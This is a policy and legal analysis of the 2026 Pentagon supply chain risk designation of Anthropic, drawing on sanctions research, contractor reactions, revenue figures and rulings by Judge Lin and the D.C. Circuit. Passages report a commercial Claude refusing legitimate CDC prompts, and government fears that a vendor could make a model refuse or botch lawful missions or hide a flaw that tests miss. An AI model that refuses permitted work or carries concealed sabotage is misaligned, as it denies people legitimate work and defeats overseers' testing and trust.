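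The 35 percent figure from the newer database counts only sanctions that governments imposed, so it leaves out cases where the threat alone was enough. Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that a target that would rather concede than bear the sanctions should concede before they begin. If so, most successful coercion would end at the threat, and the sanctions that governments impose would mostly be the hard cases.

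Leaving out threats can greatly lower the measured success rate of sanctions. If a government threatens 100 targets, 40 might give in at once and another 15 after it imposes sanctions on the remaining 60. The success rate would be 25 percent for imposed sanctions alone, but 55 percent with threats included. The New York Times mentions a second database, covering actual threats and sanctions up to 2005, in which the success rate is also higher when threats are included.

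This doesn't prove that a given threat is more likely to work than a given sanction. Governments choose whom to threaten, and they may pick targets that they expect to give in. They also make many threats in private. If a private threat succeeds, both sides may prefer not to admit it, and if it fails, the government may drop it to avoid embarrassment. Nobody knows whether unrecorded successes or unrecorded failures are more common.

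### Evasion by third parties

A target can also hold out by finding partners that the threat doesn't reach. Efing, Goldbach and colleagues (2023), in *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses*, used regulators' data to track German banks' lending to countries under financial sanctions. Between 2002 and 2015, banks in Germany cut this lending by about 37 percent, but their affiliates abroad often increased it. Some of these affiliates were in countries that had not imposed the sanctions, and others were in countries that had imposed them but had weak institutions.

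Evasion also depends on how many governments take part. Besedes, Goldbach and Nitsch (2017), in *You're Banned! The Effect of Sanctions on German Cross-Border Financial Flows*, found that financial sanctions quickly reduced money flows between Germany and the target. But when the European Union had acted without the United Nations, flows to the target's main trading partners rose, which suggests that money was being routed through them. Governments use secondary sanctions partly to close such routes without getting other governments to agree.

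The companies that comply may not suffer much. *Cheap talk?* (Besedes, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2021), a later study of German companies, found that those doing business with sanctioned countries were mostly large and often had other opportunities. They expanded elsewhere, sometimes in countries with close trade ties to the target, and the sanctions had no measurable effect on their total sales or employment. This helps explain why third parties give in so readily. They lose only the business they can't replace, which may be much less than the target's business appears to be worth.

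Russia has had more room to evade sanctions than most targets. In *The Global Sanctions Data Base Release 4*, Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues find that sanctions reduced Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them, but the effect was relatively small on average and very uneven. Meanwhile, some of Russia's other trade became cheaper, which Yalcin and colleagues think may offset the effect of the sanctions or even leave Russia better off.

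### What carries over to an American lab

The legal basis for secondary sanctions doesn't extend to domestic AI labs. OFAC's sanctions target foreigners, but in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the target and most of the third parties were American. The main statute behind the supply chain risk designation, Section 3252, covers only procurement for sensitive military systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons. According to Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean*, the statute gives the Pentagon no power over a contractor's other business with the designated company or investments in it.

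Congress can write a broader rule when it wants one. Unlike Section 3252, Section 889 of the defense authorization act for 2019 forbids the government to do business with any company that uses certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, even for the company's own purposes. This rule has a plausible security reason, since a spy might use a contractor's equipment to reach the government.

The February 27 order demanded that military contractors end all commercial activity with Anthropic. *The Pentagon Designates Anthropic as a Supply Chain Risk* (Wittes and Rozenshtein, 2026) called this a "secondary boycott", an order or campaign to make third parties stop all business with a target. Rozenshtein also compared it to a sanctions regime against a domestic company.

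The supplier's calculation carries over much better than the law does, because it depends on what the supplier expects officials to do, and officials might act without clear authority. Three days after the order, the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher told clients in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) that the order appeared to go beyond the statute "but could be enforced informally". The firm could not rule out that the Pentagon would threaten other companies with the same designation for working with Anthropic, even on business unrelated to the government. It advised contractors to review immediately where they used Anthropic's technology in products for the government and to prepare alternatives.

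This advice was sensible, and it did not tell clients to drop Anthropic altogether. But it shows how over-compliance could begin when cautious lawyers have to plan for an order they think is probably unlawful. It is not evidence of how far suppliers and customers actually went.

An American supplier probably faces less danger than the BNP Paribas case suggests. The bank had broken the law and hidden it for years, whereas a cloud company breaks no law by selling computing to a lab. The cloud company can also go to court before it has lost everything. But the government can decline to renew a contract without proving anything, and a company may never learn why it lost the next contract.

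The success rates are the part of the sanctions literature that applies least well to labs. Pape gives three reasons why states resist: nationalism makes people willing to suffer, a capable government can find substitutes for what it has lost, and rulers can shift the cost onto their opponents. A lab has some equivalent of the first if its staff believe in its commitments. It is much less able to find substitutes or shift the cost, because it can't tax anyone and can run out of money within months. The Italian research institute IAI also notes that countries are more likely to give in when they already depend heavily on the side imposing sanctions, and an American lab depends on the United States more than almost any country does. So Pape's 4 percent, and perhaps even the more optimistic estimate of one third, is probably too low for a government that puts serious pressure on a lab. Nobody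 knows how much too low, because there is no comparable set of cases about companies.

Drezner's argument about threats should apply to labs too. Public fights like Anthropic's would then be the exceptions, in which the target refused. A lab that quietly weakened a safety commitment after an official called would not appear in any data.

Evasion should be harder in the domestic case. The German banks' affiliates could lend more because they were under other governments, but a foreign subsidiary of Amazon still has a parent company that sells to the Pentagon. Large amounts of computing are also hard to hide. The threat has no force against companies with no government business to lose, so they are the lab's best remaining partners. They could keep buying Anthropic's models, but few of them own enough chips to run a frontier lab.

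## The Pentagon's 2026 order that contractors cut ties with Anthropic

The February 27 order is the closest thing so far to a secondary sanction on an American AI lab, so it is a rough test of how third parties react to that kind of threat. The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Judge Rita Lin based it largely on emails and sworn statements, and the two sides agree on most of the facts.

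### From contract talks to an ultimatum

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024 through the software company Palantir. By early 2026 it was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to CBS News' *Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed the government to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, for example, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human intervention. Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or technically block a forbidden use.

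In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth instructed officials to put this kind of clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Officials made the same demand of three other labs. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official claimed that one of them had accepted it and the other two were more flexible than Anthropic.

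Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these limits unacceptable.

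The Pentagon replied that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that its own policies restrict autonomous weapons. So the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should decide. The Pentagon can change its policies whenever it likes, but it would have needed Anthropic's consent to change their contract.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act instead.

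On February 26 Michael told CBS News that the Pentagon had offered to acknowledge in writing the laws and policies that restrict both uses. Beyond that, he said, people "have to trust your military to do the right thing". Anthropic thought the legal language attached to this offer would let the Pentagon ignore the safeguards at will. Amodei publicly refused the offer the same day.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. In the same post, he told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

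Michael completed a four-page risk memorandum on March 2, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. Anthropic received two letters about it the next day, each citing a different statute, and sued on March 9. On March 26, Lin blocked the president's directive, the February 27 order and one of the two designations.

Some officials were also angry about a staff memo in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and suggested that the government was punishing Anthropic for not praising Trump. Semafor reported that the memo's leak spurred the administration to carry out its threat. The leak can't explain the designation itself, because the news site The Information published the memo on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation.

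### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's strongest argument rests on its dependence on the model. A military that has built a model into its planning can't easily replace it during a war, and nobody can fully inspect how the model works. A vendor that thinks some lawful missions are wrong has a motive to make the model refuse them or do them badly, and commanders might discover this only in combat. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who sees merit on both sides, argued by analogy in a column quoted by Fortune (2026) that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then decide which missions it could fly.

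Michael thought several events had made the danger more concrete. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He described this as an "approval role" in military operations. An Anthropic executive talking to a Pentagon software vendor had also questioned the use of Claude in an operation. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) apparently describes the same incident, in which Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

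The government's lawyers added an example from outside the military. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody suggested that the company had intended harm. Still, the incident shows that a vendor's safety rules can interfere with legitimate government work.

Michael also wrote that Anthropic had used private negotiations for its own public relations and had behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He thought this made the company less trustworthy and therefore increased the risk of sabotage.

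In a television interview, he then argued that Anthropic's policy preferences are "baked into the model" through its constitution, the document of principles the company uses in training, according to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*. This argument is harder for Anthropic to answer than the complaint about contract terms, because a new contract wouldn't change what the model had learned. But it fits badly with the ultimatum. Hegseth had offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed, but signing on February 27 would not have removed a danger that came from Claude's training.

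Anthropic could not interfere during an operation, because a deployed model is a fixed file that the company can't reach, alter or shut off. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it. The government did not dispute this evidence. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version before delivering it. That is harder to rule out, since tests can miss a well-hidden flaw, but any AI vendor could do the same. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other opaque AI models, so the only difference was the government's distrust of the company.

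People can reasonably disagree about how much weight that distrust deserves. Amodei had told the Pentagon before February 27 that he didn't object to Claude being used in the operation the executive had questioned. But the military often has to act on suspicions it can't prove, and two of three appeals judges later found its fear of manipulation reasonable, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

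Even if the Pentagon was right about all of this, its argument supports only keeping Claude out of military systems and contractors' work on them. For that purpose, Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) called the designation a very blunt tool but arguably the best one available, since canceling Anthropic's own contract would not by itself have stopped other contractors from building Claude into military software. The Pentagon's argument doesn't justify barring a company that makes tank parts from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

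### Three measures of different reach

The government announced its measures at nearly the same time, and much of the early news coverage treated them as a single measure. They differ greatly in whom they affect, and only one closely resembles a secondary sanction.

| Measure | Where it came from | Example of what it forbids | Nearest equivalent in sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government stops buying | Trump's post of February 27 | An arts agency using Claude to design its website | Primary sanction |
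| Contractors may not use Claude in Pentagon work | Designations received on March 4 | Anthropic supplying software for a weapons system as a subcontractor | None, since it is a condition on the Pentagon's own purchases |
| Contractors may not deal with Anthropic at all | Hegseth's post of February 27 | A military supplier renting computers to Anthropic | Secondary sanction |

Federal agencies carried out the president's directive quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Claude the same day, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. But the direct cost to Anthropic was tiny. Its Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, but the Pentagon paid it only $2 million in 2025, according to contracting records cited by Bloomberg Government. That was about 0.01 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue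 of $14 billion in February 2026. A new State Department deal was worth $19,000, and the General Services Administration had negotiated a price of $1.

The designation had more reach, but its scope was still limited. At the hearing that preceded the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's lawyers said that the designation barred Anthropic from being a contractor or subcontractor on sensitive military systems. They agreed that a contractor could still use Claude under a general license to write software for such a system. Contractors could also use Claude in work for anyone other than the Pentagon.

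Some Pentagon officials took a broader view. On March 5, the chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, and to add the restriction to all current and future contracts. A contractor who read that instruction and then heard the lawyers' account three weeks later could reasonably have been unsure which to follow.

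The February 27 order went much further than either, because it covered Anthropic's suppliers as well as its customers. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) discloses that its two main cloud providers, Google and Amazon Web Services, each own at least 10 percent of its stock. Taken literally, the order required them to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to divest if Hegseth got his way. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, said a ban covering all military contractors would be "a death blow" to Anthropic.

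The government's lawyers eventually conceded that no statute authorized this order, but Hegseth never withdrew it. At the March hearing, the lawyers would not agree to an injunction against it and said the Pentagon would "take action as needed". Contractors therefore faced an order that was probably unlawful but still officially in force.

Michael softened the threat within about a week. He said on a podcast that he didn't want Lockheed Martin designing weapons for him with Claude, but that Boeing was welcome to use it for commercial jets. He also dismissed as "rumors" claims that officials had urged private companies to avoid Anthropic, according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*. A podcast interview doesn't bind the Pentagon, but it probably made contractors think they were less likely to be punished for using Claude in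 civilian work.

### How suppliers and customers reacted

The few public reactions fit fairly well with the prediction that partners with little at stake in the lab leave first.

Lockheed Martin gave in almost at once. It said it would follow the president's and the Pentagon's direction and look for other AI models (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). The company expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on any single vendor. Lockheed depends on military contracts and could replace Claude easily, so it had very little reason to take a risk for Anthropic. Its statement doesn't make clear whether it went further than it had to. If Lockheed used Claude only in work for the Pentagon, it did roughly what the formal designation would soon require, but if it also dropped Claude for its office work or foreign customers, it did more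 than that.

Microsoft, which has far more commercial business to protect, had its lawyers study the designation, and they concluded that the company could keep offering Claude to every customer except the Pentagon through products such as GitHub and Microsoft 365. Google supported the same reading, according to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Amodei in the days after the order. Amazon and Google signed their multi-gigawatt expansions with Anthropic in April. Nvidia doesn't seem to have taken a public position.

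Microsoft spoke after the March 4 letters, when its lawyers could study a formal designation and see that it was narrower than Hegseth's post. Amazon and Google signed their expansions after a judge had blocked the order. So nobody knows what the cloud companies would have done if the broad order had stayed in force for a year and officials had punished the first company to ignore it. Their behavior is good evidence that a large supplier will stay with a lab when it has a respectable legal argument and a lot to lose by leaving, but weaker evidence that it would stay if the Pentagon began withholding contracts.

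Smaller companies seem to have been more nervous. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, expressing what it called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". Defense contractors that had built Claude into their products reviewed how much they relied on it, and many looked for ways to stop. Several law firms advised contractors to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. One of Anthropic's partners, which had a multimillion-dollar annual contract, switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The designation didn't cover that agency but the president's directive did, so the partner may have been anticipating what the agency would want.

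Trade associations representing government contractors also told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that the measures had led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Their members were unsure what to do about products that Claude had already helped to write. These accounts come from Anthropic and its supporters, and they don't include a count of the customers who left. An inquiry from a worried customer is much less serious than a cancellation. But the government didn't dispute the accounts, and they are what you would expect if companies were starting to over-comply.

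Consumers, by contrast, signed up for Claude at a rate of more than a million a day in the first week of March, and it became the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. The Pentagon had no leverage over them, and some wanted to reward Anthropic for refusing. The sign-ups probably offset only a small part of any loss, since more than 80 percent of Anthropic's business came from companies, according to a CNBC report republished by LightSource.

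The Pentagon may also have frightened some of its future suppliers. Mortlock and colleagues advised companies thinking of becoming government contractors to weigh the risks to their business and reputation before entering negotiations with the administration.

### Forecast losses and actual revenue

Anthropic told the court that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". In its other lawsuit, it put possible cancellations at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had an interest in giving a large number because it was trying to show that it needed urgent help, but the government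 offered no competing estimate. The 100 percent figure assumes that every client connected to the Pentagon would leave.

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to nearly $20 billion in early March and $30 billion by the end of that month. The government's lawyers cited reports of further growth in April and June as a sign that the designation had not really damaged Anthropic's reputation.

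Lin rightly gave the April and June figures little weight, because by then she had blocked the order. From March 26, contractors could cite a court order if they kept buying from Anthropic, so later sales mostly reflect how Anthropic did without the boycott. The General Services Administration restored Claude on April 3, the day after the injunction took effect, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

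The growth in March is more informative because the order was in force for most of that month. It makes an immediate collapse very unlikely, but it could still mask a substantial loss. If defense-related customers worth $2 billion a year had left in March, Anthropic's annualized revenue would have risen to $30 billion instead of $32 billion, and an outsider would have seen only rapid growth. Companies also need time to cancel contracts and rebuild software around another model, and the order stood for less than four weeks before the injunction.

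Customers may have stayed because they expected a court to block the order. On the day it was issued, Anthropic promised to sue. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, told Bloomberg that courts would throw out a ban on unrelated business "quite quickly". A company that believed this had good reason to wait a month before doing anything expensive. Customers might therefore react quite differently than they did in March if they expected an order to last.

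The months after the injunction aren't a clean comparison either. Lin's ruling didn't cover the designation under the second statute, and an appeals court left that one in place on April 8, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports. So some of the pressure on contractors continued through the spring and summer, while the broadest part stopped.

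A better test would be a difference-in-differences study like the one by Borchert and colleagues, comparing Anthropic's customers that have Pentagon contracts with similar customers that have none. Anthropic has the sales records needed to do this. The comparison would probably still understate the damage, because customers without military business may also have been frightened. It also couldn't easily separate the effects of the February 27 order from those of the president's directive, issued the same afternoon, or the designation that followed within a week.

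## What American courts have allowed and forbidden

A company can sue when officials threaten its business partners, even if nobody has threatened the company itself. The Supreme Court established this in 1963, in a case brought by paperback publishers.

### Threats against intermediaries

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. Its notices thanked him in advance for cooperating and reminded him that the commission could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. The commission could not ban or seize books itself, but the distributor pulled the listed titles, and a police officer came by to check. Four publishers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled that this informal censorship violated the Constitution.

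In *Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015), a federal appeals court ordered Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, to stop pressuring Visa and Mastercard to cut off a website, even though he had no authority to regulate either company. Dart wanted to shut down the adult section of Backpage, a classified advertising site. After suing a similar site, Craigslist, and losing, he wrote to Visa and Mastercard, demanding that they stop handling payments for Backpage's ads and hinting that they might be breaking money-laundering law. Both companies dropped Backpage within days. They had little to gain by resisting, since one website's fees were a tiny part of their business.

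*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, an official who had legal authority over insurers in New York. According to the National Rifle Association, she privately told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook other violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Some of the NRA's insurance programs were illegal, and Vullo could enforce the law against them, but she could not use that power to punish the NRA for its views.

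Under these cases, officials may criticize a company and urge third parties to drop it, but they may not threaten those parties to suppress or punish speech. In *Vullo* the Court considered how much power the official had over the intermediary, how she worded the demand, whether the intermediary took it as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. Most of these factors would weigh against Hegseth's February 27 order. He controls the contracts, he phrased the order as a command, and law firms took it seriously enough to warn their clients.

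But this doctrine protects speech, and a safety commitment is only partly speech. Dario Amodei's essays about autonomous weapons are clearly speech, but a contract clause that forbids autonomous weapons is a business term, and a model trained to refuse a task is a product. A lab that relies on these cases therefore has to show that the government targeted its partners because of something the lab said.

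### Two statutes, two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. Congress gave the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit sole jurisdiction over actions under Section 4713. The company's other challenges, including those to the February 27 order and the president's directive that agencies stop using Claude, went to Judge Rita Lin in the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

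| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who may use it | The Pentagon | The head of any agency |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Feared result | Surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" its function | Surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its function |
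| Advance notice to the supplier | Not in the statute | Required, unless national security is urgent |
| Ruling | Lin struck down the designation on August 27, 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2 to 1, on September 25, 2026 |

Having two statutes helped the government, because Anthropic had to win both cases to get Claude back into all military work.

### What counts as a supply chain risk

Lin read Section 3252 as a law against covert attacks. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Emil Michael claimed in his risk memorandum that Anthropic's restrictive contract terms were enough to meet the definition. Lin disagreed, because a vendor that openly insists on its terms isn't behaving like a saboteur. She also thought the statute's limits would be meaningless if the Pentagon could apply the label to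 any supplier it found too arrogant or difficult to trust.

Section 4713 is broader, and Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, read it literally. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he reasoned that Anthropic is a "person", that it manipulates a product's design by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that it denies the military the product's function when Claude refuses a military request. Katsas accepted that the company's intentions were good, but he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

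Anthropic answered that it has no back door into a deployed model, which Lin had found to be undisputed. Katsas didn't think this settled the matter, because Anthropic shapes every new version and the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever. He also thought the danger was more than hypothetical, and in the D.C. Circuit's opinion he cited the government requests that Claude had refused and the dispute over its use in an overseas operation.

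Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words before it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it applies only to acts that are deliberately subversive and deceptive. In her view, Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She also reasoned that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own.

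The statute's wording gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others don't require malice. It also wrote "any person" where the older law had said "an adversary". There is a practical reason for the majority's reading too, since a model that refuses an order in combat can get soldiers killed whatever its maker intended.

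But the majority's reading seems to have no clear limit. All the leading labs train their models to refuse some requests, so an agency head who objects to a refusal could label any of them a supply chain risk. The same seems true of a drone maker whose software keeps its aircraft away from airports. The remaining protection is that the agency head must find that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are unavailable, but the majority did not make those findings difficult. Henderson's reading avoids this problem and still covers a vendor that secretly tampers with its product, so it seems better overall.

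Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own records describe different threats. The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

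The majority's reading may also affect what form a safety commitment should take. A refusal trained into a model fits the definition fairly easily because it changes what the product does, while a limit that exists only in a contract fits less well. But this offers a lab little reassurance, since the majority also counted the dispute over Anthropic's contract as a reason for doubt.

The two courts conflict about the Constitution but not, formally, about the statutes. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252.

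### Whether the government punished speech

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those measures. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures without the speech.

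The government argued that a disagreement over a contract involves no protected speech. Lin rejected this, partly because the Supreme Court had refused in *Vullo* to treat an attack on a group's business relationships as unrelated to speech. She also quoted Trump, who had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth, who had accused it of "a master class in arrogance", and cited Michael's complaint about Anthropic's hostility in the press.

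The government's better argument was that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the "all lawful uses" term, which suggests the refusal was the real reason for the designation. Lin answered that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the quarrel became public. Lin added that the government would have had the same fear of secret tampering if Anthropic had signed, so the refusal doesn't explain the designation.

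Michael's behavior also hurt the government's case. On March 4, two days after he finished the memorandum calling Anthropic hostile, he emailed the company a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The D.C. Circuit nevertheless found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the judges were partly answering different questions. Katsas asked whether Anthropic's support for regulation had caused the exclusion, and it probably hadn't. Lin asked whether the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand had caused the whole set of measures, including two angry social media posts that the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing. Lin's evidence on that question is strong, especially for the posts, but it is weaker for the designation,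 which the Pentagon might have made even if Anthropic had kept quiet.

A lab's legal protection therefore depends partly on how careless officials are. A future defense secretary who wanted the same concession could send a polite letter that mentioned only the contract. A lab that refused without speaking publicly would have an even weaker First Amendment claim, although its safety commitment would be the same.

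### Notice, alternatives and deference

Both courts also had to decide whether the Pentagon could act before hearing Anthropic's side. Lin held that it could not. The government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, so the Fifth Amendment required notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless there was an emergency. She found no emergency, since the Pentagon decided when to install any new model. Notice would also have let Anthropic easily correct the mistaken belief that it could switch off Claude in the middle of an operation.

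The D.C. Circuit thought that notice after the decision was enough. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth turned the company down on June 3. The majority reasoned that hearing Anthropic's arguments earlier would have made no difference, because he rejected them anyway. That may well be true of Hegseth, but as a general rule it is too generous to agencies. An official's refusal to reverse a decision he has publicly committed to is weak evidence of what he would have decided with an open mind. Five weeks earlier, in a case about the Chinese company Hesai, the same court had refused to presume that a chance to respond beforehand would have made no difference.

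Both statutes also require the Pentagon to consider less intrusive measures first. Lin found no evidence in the record that it had. In identical letters to six congressional committees, Hegseth had written only that such measures weren't reasonably available. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could just stop buying Claude if it didn't trust the model. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The majority sided with the government, holding that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor.

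That conclusion rests on deference, which means that judges give weight to officials' judgment on matters the officials know better. Katsas thought the Secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the ruling. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that he and Rao had questioned at the May hearing whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all. Lin agreed that the government deserves deference on national security, but she wanted some evidence for its judgment.

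Courts have good reason to defer to officials here. Judges don't know how reliable a model has to be before a commander can depend on it, and they don't face the consequences if they guess wrong. But deference makes most sense when officials have used their expertise in deciding, and in this case the analysis came after the decision.

### What each ruling leaves in force

The secondary boycott was the easiest part of the case, because the government had conceded that no statute authorized it. Its lawyers still argued that the court should ignore Hegseth's post, since he couldn't have meant to issue an order he had no power to issue. Lin replied that this would defeat the purpose of judicial review, because an official could then avoid review by exceeding his legal authority far enough.

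No court has had to decide how *Bantam Books* applies to a lab's cloud provider. Lin decided the First Amendment claim under the ordinary retaliation test and struck down the boycott separately because no statute authorized it.

| Measure | Ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive that all agencies stop using Claude | Unlawful retaliation, without due process | Agencies may not carry it out, but each may still drop Claude for lawful reasons |
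| Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties | No statutory authority | Void |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Outside the definition, and made without the required steps | Void |
| Designation under Section 4713 | Upheld | The Pentagon and its contractors may not use Claude in the department's information systems |

The designation that survived is much narrower than the February 27 order. Section 4713 lets an agency refuse to contract with a supplier and bar others from using that supplier in work for the agency. The D.C. Circuit's ruling would not stop a military contractor from renting computers to Anthropic or using Claude in work for commercial customers.

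Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers. Anthropic had argued that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave him the power to order every agency to stop using one company's products. Lin ruled that exceeding a statute does not in itself violate the Constitution, and that Anthropic had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing. She instead blocked the directive because of its motive and the lack of notice, so a president who gave notice and a neutral reason might be able to issue a similar directive lawfully.

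On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also points to the conflict with Lin's ruling and with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions.

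On November 20, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favor of the executive. Three cases are few to generalize from, and appeals courts turn down most such petitions. Still, a divided panel, a broad reading of a statute and a conflict with another federal court are all reasons to expect better odds than usual. If the petition fails, Anthropic can still go to the Supreme Court.

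### Harm before an injunction

Lin acted quickly for a federal judge. She blocked the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued and 27 days after Hegseth's post. But she didn't issue her final ruling until August 27, six months after the post, and the D.C. Circuit took 200 days after filing to decide its case.

The lab's losses from those 27 days depend mostly on how many customers come back. If a threat drives away customers who spend $2 billion a year and they all return after 27 days, the lab loses about $150 million. If half never return, it loses another $1 billion every year from then on, and an injunction cannot force them to come back.

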